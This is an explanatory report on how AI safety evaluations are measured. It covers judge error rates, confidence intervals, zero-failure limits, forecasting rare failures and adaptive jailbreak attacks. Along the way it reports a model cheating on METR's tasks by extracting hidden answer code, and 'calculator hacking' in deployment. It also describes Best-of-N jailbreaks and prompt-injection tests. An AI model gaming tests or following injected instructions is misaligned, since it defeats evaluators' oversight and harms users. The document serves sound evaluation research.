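False alarms accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the five methods, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless responses is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attack would then probably count as a success even though every response was harmless.

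Schwinn and colleagues multiplied attack success rates by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this adjustment moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. The adjustment corrects for false alarms but not for harmful responses that the judge missed. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, five flagged responses would have a 71% chance of including at least one that was truly harmful.

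Adding more judges does not reliably correct scoring errors. Schwinn and colleagues found that, for some requests, the four judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three language models agreed with their reference slightly less often than the best of the three alone (88.1% against 89.3%). Judges with similar training may make similar mistakes, so a vote can repeat an error instead of correcting it.

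Schwinn and colleagues also offer a set of 41 requests that are easier to judge, on which average accuracy rose to 70%. Using only these requests would make a test's score more dependable, but the harms that are easiest to recognize are not necessarily the most serious.

A high rate of agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If 30 of 1,000 responses are harmful, a judge that labels everything safe agrees with a perfect human rater 97% of the time but has a kappa of 0, meaning no agreement beyond chance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar case when they compared verdicts on the same advice in six languages. One judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but agreement beyond chance was only 0.09 on a scale similar to kappa, because the judge labeled nearly everything safe. The useful figures are sensitivity, the share of harmful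 responses that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of harmless responses that it passes.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If testers know both figures, they can estimate the true rate from the observed one. The judge's count contains the harmful responses it catches plus the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

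Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends using it for language-model judges and estimating sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have also labelled.

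Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 8% of a model's responses as harmful. The true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5%. In 1,000 responses, about 35 are harmful, and the judge flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 965 harmless ones. Most of the 80 flagged responses are therefore false alarms, even though the judge is fairly good.

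Suppose the same judge flags only 4% of responses. The formula gives (0.04 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or −1.2%, which is impossible. The judge should flag about 5% of responses even if none is harmful, so the test cannot distinguish the model's true rate from zero. Lee and colleagues replace negative values with zero, but that zero doesn't prove that the model is harmless. If the judge's specificity were 97%, the same 4% would imply a true rate of 1.1%.

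The estimated true rate for the first model also depends heavily on specificity. An observed rate of 8% implies a true rate of 5.7% if specificity is 97%, but 1.2% if it is 93%. When harm is rare, testers need to measure specificity very precisely, which takes many human labels of harmless responses. A report's confidence interval should include the uncertainty in these labels.

A judge's errors can make the observed rate of harmful responses too high or too low, depending on the true rate. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, false alarms and missed harms cancel out when a third of the responses are harmful. The observed rate is too high when fewer are harmful, because false alarms then outnumber missed harms, and too low when more are.

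Whether a judge overstates or understates harm depends partly on how many of the responses are harmful, which researchers sometimes overlook. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how tense and language affect refusals, compared its judge with human labels on 270 responses. The judge missed 26 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones, and the paper concludes that its attack success rates are lower bounds. But the sample contained about 195 harmful responses and 75 harmless ones, so sensitivity and specificity were both about 87%. At those rates, the judge understates harm only when more than half of the responses are harmful, and a true rate of 10% would appear as about 21%.

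The correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a judge that does no better than chance. If this denominator is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting the denominator so that readers can see when a corrected score is too unstable to use.

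Fiedler also warns against using one set of error rates for two models. In a test with biology questions, one judge's denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Fiedler found that sharing error rates between models could cause the correction to confidently rank the less accurate model higher. The test used exam answers rather than harmful requests, but the same problem could arise when a developer compares a model before and after mitigation.

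Suppose safety training cuts a model's rate of harmful responses from 40% to 20% but makes the remaining harmful responses more hedged. The judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, while its specificity stays at 95%, so it flags 39% of responses before training and 16% after. If the developer corrects both figures with the original error rates, the harmful rate seems to fall to 13% instead of 20%. This overstates the effect of the training, because the judge misses a larger share of harmful responses afterwards.

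No formula can correct the failure rate reported by a judge that finds no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure and reported a failure rate of 0% on one batch. If specificity is perfect, an observed rate of 0% gives a corrected rate of 0% whether sensitivity is 90% or 20%. To find missed failures, somebody has to read a sample of the responses that the judge passed.

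### When the scoring rule decides the headline

A scoring problem can remain even when everyone agrees about what the model did. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

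| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the test's reliable range |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest is more than 20 times as large and would put it far ahead of both.

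Each rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a weakness. Counting such an attempt as a failure can understate the model's skill, because it might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which explains why the interval is so wide.

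METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models is based instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Anyone who quotes 11.3 hours should therefore also give the scoring rule and the other two results. The cheating also matters for safety, but none of the three figures measures it. METR reports a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

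### What to ask for

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency NIST released for comment in early 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". A reader therefore can't assume that a developer has checked its judge, and should look for evidence of this in the developer's report.

The report should name the exact version of the judge and publish its full prompt, including the definition of harm and any cut-off. It should also explain how the testers scored refusals, partial answers, cheating and responses that the judge failed to classify. Zhang's results suggest trying several wordings of the judge's prompt and reporting the range of scores. If a conclusion holds under only one wording, it depends on the judge as much as on the model.

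People should check the same kind of outputs that produced the score, from the same model, languages and attacks. They should not see the judge's verdicts, and they should read both responses that the judge flagged and responses that it passed. Suppose a judge flags 80 of 1,000 responses. People read all 80 and find that 32 are harmful. They also read a random 200 of the other 920 and find one harmful response, which suggests about 4.6 among all 920. The estimated rate of harmful responses is then (32 + 4.6)/1,000, or 3.7%. This method doesn't need error rates from another test, but the estimate of missed harm is based on a single response, so a larger sample would be better.

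Finally, the report should give sensitivity and specificity for each category of harm, because a judge can do well overall and badly in a serious category. If a judge catches 176 of 180 harmful responses about harassment but only 4 of 20 about chemical weapons, its overall sensitivity is 90%, although it misses 80% of the harmful responses about chemical weapons. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that most of their judges gave fairly consistent safety verdicts across languages on violent and criminal requests but were much less consistent on regulated advice. They had no human labels, so even the consistent verdicts may be wrong.

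## How many failures a test could have missed

Even a perfect judge can only count the failures that happen during the test. A model that fails rarely enough may produce none and get a perfect score, although its true failure rate is not zero. The size of the test determines how high that rate could be.

The prompt-injection results for deep research are a good example. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page, hoping that the model will follow them instead of the user's. OpenAI tried five such attacks, each in a text version and a version with images. The published percentages correspond to these counts of successful attacks:

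| Aim of the attack | Text, before mitigation | Text, after | Images, before | Images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "hacked" | 8 of 198 (4.04%) | 0 of 197 | 3 of 32 (9.38%) | 0 of 39 |
| Answer "access granted" | 6 of 192 | 0 of 196 | 3 of 28 | 0 of 32 |
| Give a random location | 7 of 200 | 1 of 197 | 5 of 27 | 1 of 38 |
| Advertise a website | 6 of 197 | 0 of 197 | 2 of 37 | 0 of 35 |
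| Do an irrelevant translation | 3 of 199 | 0 of 198 | 5 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| **All five** | **30 of 986** | **1 of 985** | **18 of 161** | **1 of 181** |

### What zero failures can rule out

If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

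If the true success rate were above the limit, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one success. The limit is 1.5% for the 197 text attacks in the first row and 7.4% for the 39 image attacks. The card reports 0.00% for both, but the image result is compatible with a success rate about five times as high as the text result allows.

The shortcut 3/n, where n is the number of cases, gives limits of 1.5% and 7.7%. Some software gives a slightly higher limit, about 1.9% for 197 cases, because it calculates a two-sided interval and allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Real attackers can adapt, and OpenAI expects some to use more advanced attacks.

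### Whether the drop could be chance

Fisher's exact test compares two small groups without any approximation. The first row has 395 text attacks, of which 8 succeeded. If mitigation had made no difference, those 8 successes could have landed in either column. The chance that all 8 would land among the 198 attacks before mitigation is

198/395 × 197/394 × … × 191/388 = 0.4%

Adding the chance of an equally lopsided result in the other direction raises this to 0.7%. Researchers conventionally treat anything below 5% as hard to attribute to chance, so the drop for text is clear.

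For images, only 3 of 71 attacks succeeded, and the probability that all 3 would fall by chance among the 32 attacks made before mitigation is 32/71 × 31/70 × 30/69, or 8.7%. With one more success before mitigation, that probability would have been 3.7%. The evidence for the drop from 9.38% to zero is weaker than the evidence for the drop for text, although the image drop looks more impressive.

The 9.38% success rate before mitigation is an estimate from 32 cases. Treating it as the true rate gives only a 2% chance of seeing no successes in 39 attacks, but this calculation ignores the uncertainty in the estimate.

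Combining the five image attacks gives much stronger evidence that the mitigation helped. Successes fell from 18 of 161 to 1 of 181, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times if all the cases were independent. But they may not be independent, because the similar counts in each row suggest that OpenAI tried all five attacks on the same 40 or so tasks, and a task vulnerable to one attack may be vulnerable to the others. The image mitigation probably helped, but the combined figures overstate how sure a reader can be. Nor can a significance test show that safety training caused the improvement, since the pre-mitigation model also had different post-training.

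### Cases that are missing

The number of cases differs between the columns, and OpenAI does not explain why. Some runs may have crashed or timed out, or the grader may have been unable to classify some answers. This would matter little if the missing cases were random. But if following an injected instruction tends to make a run crash, excluding crashed runs also excludes successful attacks.

Missing cases could have a large effect on the image results. After mitigation, OpenAI counted 39 cases for the "hacked" attack but 32 for "access granted". If both used the same tasks, the second is missing at least 7 cases. If all 7 were successful attacks, its success rate would be 7/39, or 18%, above the 10.71% before mitigation. This is unlikely, but a reader cannot rule it out without knowing how many cases OpenAI tried, how many it left out and why.

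### Intervals around a score

When a test has some failures, a confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true failure rate. A method for calculating 95% intervals should produce a range that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

In the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI gives o4-mini a score of 0.93 on extremist propaganda and notes that the category has only 30 prompts, of which the model correctly refused 28. The textbook method starts with the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true rate:

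standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

Here s is the score and n the number of cases. For 28 out of 30 the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives an interval from 84% to 102%, which is impossible at the top end. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates would make the observed score unsurprising:

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

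A score of 0.93 on 30 prompts has a 95% Wilson interval from 79% to 98%. OpenAI's o3 refused all 30 prompts, for a score of 1 and an interval from 89% to 100%. By an exact test, a difference at least this large would occur 49% of the time between two equally safe models, so these scores don't show that o3 is better in this category.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked several methods of computing confidence intervals on simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones, which treat every true rate as equally likely at first and then update on the results.

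*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook confidence interval for tests with many questions. That is reasonable for a capability score near 50%, but for rare failures the number of failures matters more than the number of questions. If a model's true failure rate is 0.1%, a test with 2,000 cases will contain no failures 14% of the time. The textbook interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

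### Which variation an interval covers

A model may score differently in a second test because it answers the same questions differently or because the questions are new. An interval may reflect only the first kind of variation.

The deep research card's intervals for dangerous-capability tests are of this limited kind. OpenAI used the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing results. OpenAI resampled the model's attempts at each problem but kept the set of problems fixed. It warns that this can make the intervals too narrow, especially when a test has few problems or the model nearly always succeeds or fails at a problem.

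For example, suppose a model tries 10 hacking problems 20 times each, always solves 7 of them and never solves the other 3. Resampling the attempts gives 70% every time, so the interval has zero width. That width is correct if the claim concerns only these 10 problems. If they are a sample of all problems of the same kind, the model has solved 7 out of 10, and the Wilson interval runs from 40% to 89%.

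Miller's analysis shows how much extra attempts can help. With n questions and K answers to each,

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

If the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly from impossible to certain, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. Additional answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance that comes from differences between questions remains, and only adding questions reduces it.

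The questions also have to be independent. Many tests contain clusters, such as several questions about one passage or several wordings of one request. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the clusters tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions.

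The same problem affects a zero-failure limit. If a model refuses 100 harmful requests in five wordings each, 0 failures in 500 seems to put the failure rate below 0.6%. But if the model always treats the five wordings alike, the test has only 100 independent cases and the limit is 3%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the correct ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

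### Comparing models on the same items

When two models take the same test, a paired comparison uses the difference on each item. Suppose Model A fails on 30 of 500 harmful requests and Model B on 18. Comparing only the totals gives a difference of 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 5.0, so the models could be equally safe.

Now suppose the item-by-item results show that both models failed on 16 of the requests, A alone failed on 14, and B alone failed on 2. The 16 shared failures don't help show which model is safer, so we compare only the 14 and the 2. If the models were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would happen only 0.4% of the time. Model A is clearly worse, although the totals are the same as before.

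Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra testing. But it requires item-by-item results, which system cards rarely include, and it works only if the models tend to fail on the same items. In the "hacked" image attack, no case succeeded after mitigation, so none can have succeeded both before and after. Even if the same cases were tested both times, only 3 results would have changed, and 3 changes in the same direction would occur by chance 25% of the time.

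Making more comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 shared questions and concludes that claims about which model ranks higher need both a paired analysis and a correction for multiple comparisons. Six models form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and each pair had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%.

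Before running a test, developers can calculate the smallest difference it is likely to detect. Under one set of assumptions, Miller finds that a paired test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. In his example of a test with 198 questions and one answer to each, the smallest difference that can be detected with the same probability is 13.2 points. With ten answers to each question, it is 7.5 points. Anyone who reports "no significant difference" should therefore also report the smallest difference the test was likely to detect.

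### Repeated attempts

A model with a low failure rate can still fail if people use it often enough. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula used for the chance of solving a hacking challenge within k attempts. With p = 0.1% and k = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The average number of failures is one, even though there is a 37% chance of none, because there is also a chance of two or more.

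Broadwater uses this kind of model for repeated responses but cautions that the responses may be correlated, which would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. A more serious problem is that failure rates vary between prompts. The same average of 0.1% could mean that every prompt fails once in 1,000 attempts, or that one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do:

| Chance of at least one failure | Every prompt fails 0.1% of the time | One prompt in 1,000 always fails |
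|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random prompts, one attempt each | 63% | 63% |
| One random prompt, 1,000 attempts | 63% | 0.1% |
| The worst prompt, one attempt | 0.1% | 100% |

A developer can expect the same number of failures from both models in ordinary traffic, but the second is far more dangerous if a prompt that makes it fail spreads online.

Real models are usually somewhere in between. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve over values between 0 and 1, to model how the failure rate varies between requests. When N is large, the share of requests that have not failed after N attempts at each shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). A small α means that most requests almost never fail. With an average failure rate of 0.1% and α = 0.1, about 21% of requests would fail at least once in 1,000 attempts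 and 37% in 10,000. The simple formula would give 63% and nearly 100%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this on five small open models. They sent each model 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak and compared its single most likely answer with 10,000 random ones:

| Model | Harmful in one answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
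|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second. The figures in the second column may be too high, because an automated judge checked every answer and even rare false alarms add up over 10,000 answers.

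### Estimating and forecasting rare failures

Angell and colleagues also estimate very low failure rates with importance sampling, which needs fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sample from this unsafe version. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose 200 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 4,000 times less likely to give each one. The estimated failure rate is 200/500 × 1/4,000, or 0.01%.

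On the models the researchers tested, this method generally matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the weights, and it could miss failures that the unsafe version rarely produces. It also measures the risk of a particular prompt, which may be a poor guide to the risk of similar ones. When the researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around refusals, the estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude.

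*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts failures on untested prompts from how close the model came to failing on tested ones. It estimates each test prompt's probability, p, of producing the forbidden output, even if the prompt never did so in the test. It then takes the ten riskiest prompts and extends their trend to a larger number of prompts. The trend is a straight line when risk is plotted as −log(−log p) and the number of prompts is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

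In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10^−8 and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will fail 1% of the time (10^−2) and the riskiest in 100,000 will fail 10% of the time (10^−1). A test with 1,000 prompts would probably produce no failures, but the rise from 10^−8 to 10^−4 would be a warning that larger sets of prompts could produce them.

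Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but it means that when the forecast is 1%, the true value could still be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across all their settings, the forecast was too low 34% of the time. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer took a lot of computation. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that future prompts would resemble the test prompts.

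Angell and colleagues removed one of these limitations by basing a similar forecast on their estimates for harmful answers in general. They found the forecast reliable, but the test was easy. They randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and used 30% to forecast the risk on the other 70%. Nearly every request must therefore have had rewordings in both groups, and the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

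Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the original method fails. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Such forecasts can fail because a small test may lack a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 5,000 is of a dangerous kind, a test with 250 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none, and the trend among the other prompts may not help predict the responses to that kind.

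Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to protect a password, but typically by a factor of only about three on the toxic prompts. Better forecasts don't necessarily mean a safer model, but the worst-case risk also fell in their main experiments.

A different approach uses much more realistic data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes a method that OpenAI tested on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers take conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next response. The share of bad responses is their forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

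When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. Across all types of misbehaviour that changed this much, including ones the usual tests do not cover, the method was right 84% of the time. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, which is less impressive than it sounds because problems tend to stay about as common as they were. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's.

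The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. They expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%, which is also the upper limit on the failure rate after 100,000 responses without a failure. Even this method is too coarse for dangers that would be unacceptable at a rate of one in a million.

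### How large a test has to be

These are the smallest numbers of independent cases that would support a claim about the failure rate with 95% confidence:

| Claim | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure | Failures per million requests at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 10,000 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 1,000 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 100 |

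Developers should plan to run more than the minimum number of cases, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% satisfies the first claim but has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 cases. They should also choose the number in advance, since a tester who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will sometimes succeed by luck.

For the lowest rates, people also need to check every response that the judge flags, since false alarms could easily outnumber real failures.

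By this standard, the 197 text cases in the "hacked" row are too few to show that the success rate is below 1%. All five text attacks together had 1 success in 985 cases after mitigation, which gives an upper limit of about 0.5% if the cases are independent. That is enough to claim a rate below 1% for this mix of attacks, but claiming a rate below 0.1% would require almost five times as many cases in total, with no further successes.

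## Whether test results hold for attackers and ordinary users

Even a test with varied prompts, an accurate judge and thousands of cases can poorly predict what happens after release. Attackers look for weaknesses the test didn't cover, while ordinary users mostly send requests far milder than the test prompts. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

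Many safety tests use a fixed set of attacks that researchers have published or that a company's red team wrote earlier. A determined person can try every attack in the set and then try others. The share of requests for which at least one attack in the set succeeds is therefore a lower bound on what that person could achieve, provided that the judge scored the responses correctly and the developer has not fixed anything since the test.

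A fixed set can also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores on known prompt injections that arrive through connectors, which link the model to outside services. It also reports scores on stronger injections aimed at search and function calling, the model's use of other software:

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 0.423 |
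| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The other column shows that prompt injection was still a significant problem in GPT-5.4, although the connector scores alone would suggest that OpenAI had almost solved it. However, the two tests differ in the tools they target as well as in the strength of the attacks.

Attacks that are new to a model can still be too weak if they aren't adapted to its defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google considers non-adaptive attacks useful as a baseline but expects a real attacker who knows the defence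 to optimize against it.

The same pattern appears in recent models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful goals. The two models blocked almost all the attacks that relied on fixed disguises. Most of the successful attacks adapted over several attempts, so a test limited to fixed disguises would have found few successes.

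OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but how well it predicts Astra's resistance to a determined hacker depends on whether anyone adapted the attacks to Astra's new training.

Adaptive tests can instead overstate the risk from real attackers. The testers may have more skill, time and computing power than nearly all real attackers, and they often work on a model without its filters or account monitoring. In practice, a company might suspend an attacker's account long before the attack succeeded. A high success rate under adaptive attack shows that the defence can fail, but how likely it is to fail in practice depends on the skill and resources of real attackers.

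### When two attack success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons of attack success rates often make the same kind of mistake as comparing medical treatments by survival over different periods. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three, these figures don't show that the new treatment is better.

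They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the quantities the two rates estimate. Each quantity depends on a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals matter and what resources the attacker has. The second, measurement validity, is that the test measures those quantities accurately. In practice, both rates need the same goals, budget, number of tries and standard of judging.

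Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave two attacks different numbers of tries. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the newer attack had a success rate of 89% and the older one 31%. The judge scored one response per request from the older attack. The newer attack generated 392 responses per request, and an automated scorer picked the most promising for the judge. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the newer attack could have had the higher success rate even if each of its tries was less likely to succeed. However, the older attack went through 500 rounds of refinement before its single scored response, so giving both attacks the same number of tries would not give them the same computing budget.

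Repetition can account for much of an attack's apparent success. An earlier study sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat once each and reported a success rate of 31%. The best of its 17 attack methods reached 88%, with about 50 tries per request. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests 50 times each, at a high temperature, they got at least one successful response for 83% of them. That reduced the gap between the unmodified requests and the attack from 57 points to about 5, though the comparison is approximate because they used a different judge.

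Many of those 160 requests were not very harmful. One was for an explanation of the paid subscription model of adult websites. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety, and the rates from two tests are not comparable if one test contains more of these requests.

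The judge's error rates must also be similar for both systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses. The measured failure rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge's mix of missed failures and false alarms differs between the systems.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports tests that repeated unmodified requests. The success rate was 100% when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. Changing the number and arrangement of tries also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

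The success rate of an attack with adjustable settings depends on which settings the attacker tries. Suppose that three settings succeed on 30, 25 and 20 of the same 100 requests. The best setting alone has a rate of 30%, but if the settings succeed on partly different requests, an attacker who tries all three might succeed on 50. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the rate for the best setting with the rate for all settings combined, and finds gaps of 18 to 33 percentage points across two families of attack and three models. Trying every setting also means making more attempts, so repetition may explain part of the gap.

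A reader can sometimes work out whether a mismatch between two tests could change the conclusion. Suppose a developer reports that attacks succeeded on 20% of requests for its old model, with ten tries each, and on 8% for its new model, with one try each. If attacks on the new model always succeed on the same 8% of requests, ten tries would still give 8%. If every request has an 8% chance on each independent try, ten tries would give 1 − 0.92^10, or 57%. The new model's true ten-try rate could be anywhere between 8% and 57%, which includes the old model's 20%, so a reader can't tell from these figures which model is safer.

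### Attack sets that favour one model

Two models can take exactly the same test and still not get a fair comparison. For the deep research card, OpenAI reused the hardest examples that its red teamers had found while testing o3-mini. The same card has scores from a more ordinary set of difficult requests:

| Model | Hardest o3-mini examples | Difficult refusal set |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.24 | 0.91 |
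| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Deep research | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| o1 | 0.62 | not reported |

OpenAI points out that o3-mini's low score was expected, because people had selected conversations that broke it. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 conversations, and 20 of those failures are the same. If testers keep only the 100 conversations that broke the first model, it scores 0 and the second scores 0.80, even though both fail equally often on the full set. o3-mini actually scored a little above 0, possibly because its answers vary between runs.

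These scores cannot show how much of the gap comes from selection, but o3-mini beat GPT-4o on the other set, which suggests that selection explains a good deal of it. The scores of GPT-4o, o1 and deep research are easier to compare with each other, since nobody chose the conversations for having broken those models. Comparing o3-mini with the rest would require red teamers to spend equal effort attacking each model.

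The choice of test prompts can also make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI built its current set of difficult prompts from real conversations around cases where "our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". A new model that failed just as often, but on different prompts, would score higher on this set than the models whose failures went into it, because the set would not include the new model's own failures.

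Averaging over attacks hides the most effective ones. GPT-4o scored 0.89 on the StrongReject benchmark in the deep research card, where OpenAI averaged over all attacks. It had scored 0.37 in the o3-mini card, where OpenAI counted only the most effective tenth of attacks for each prompt. Different versions of GPT-4o may explain part of the gap, but the lower score better reflects how the model would hold up against a persistent attacker.

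OpenAI explains that the worst-tenth score is more sensitive to grader errors than the average is. Suppose a model resists all 100 attacks on a request, but the grader wrongly flags two of the responses. The average is 0.98, but the worst-tenth score is 0.80 because both false alarms fall among the worst ten attacks. Developers could report both scores and have people check the responses in the worst tenth.

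### How much effort a general bypass takes

If every model can be broken with enough effort, the amount of effort required is more informative than the attack's success. Some testers now measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a range of harmful requests.

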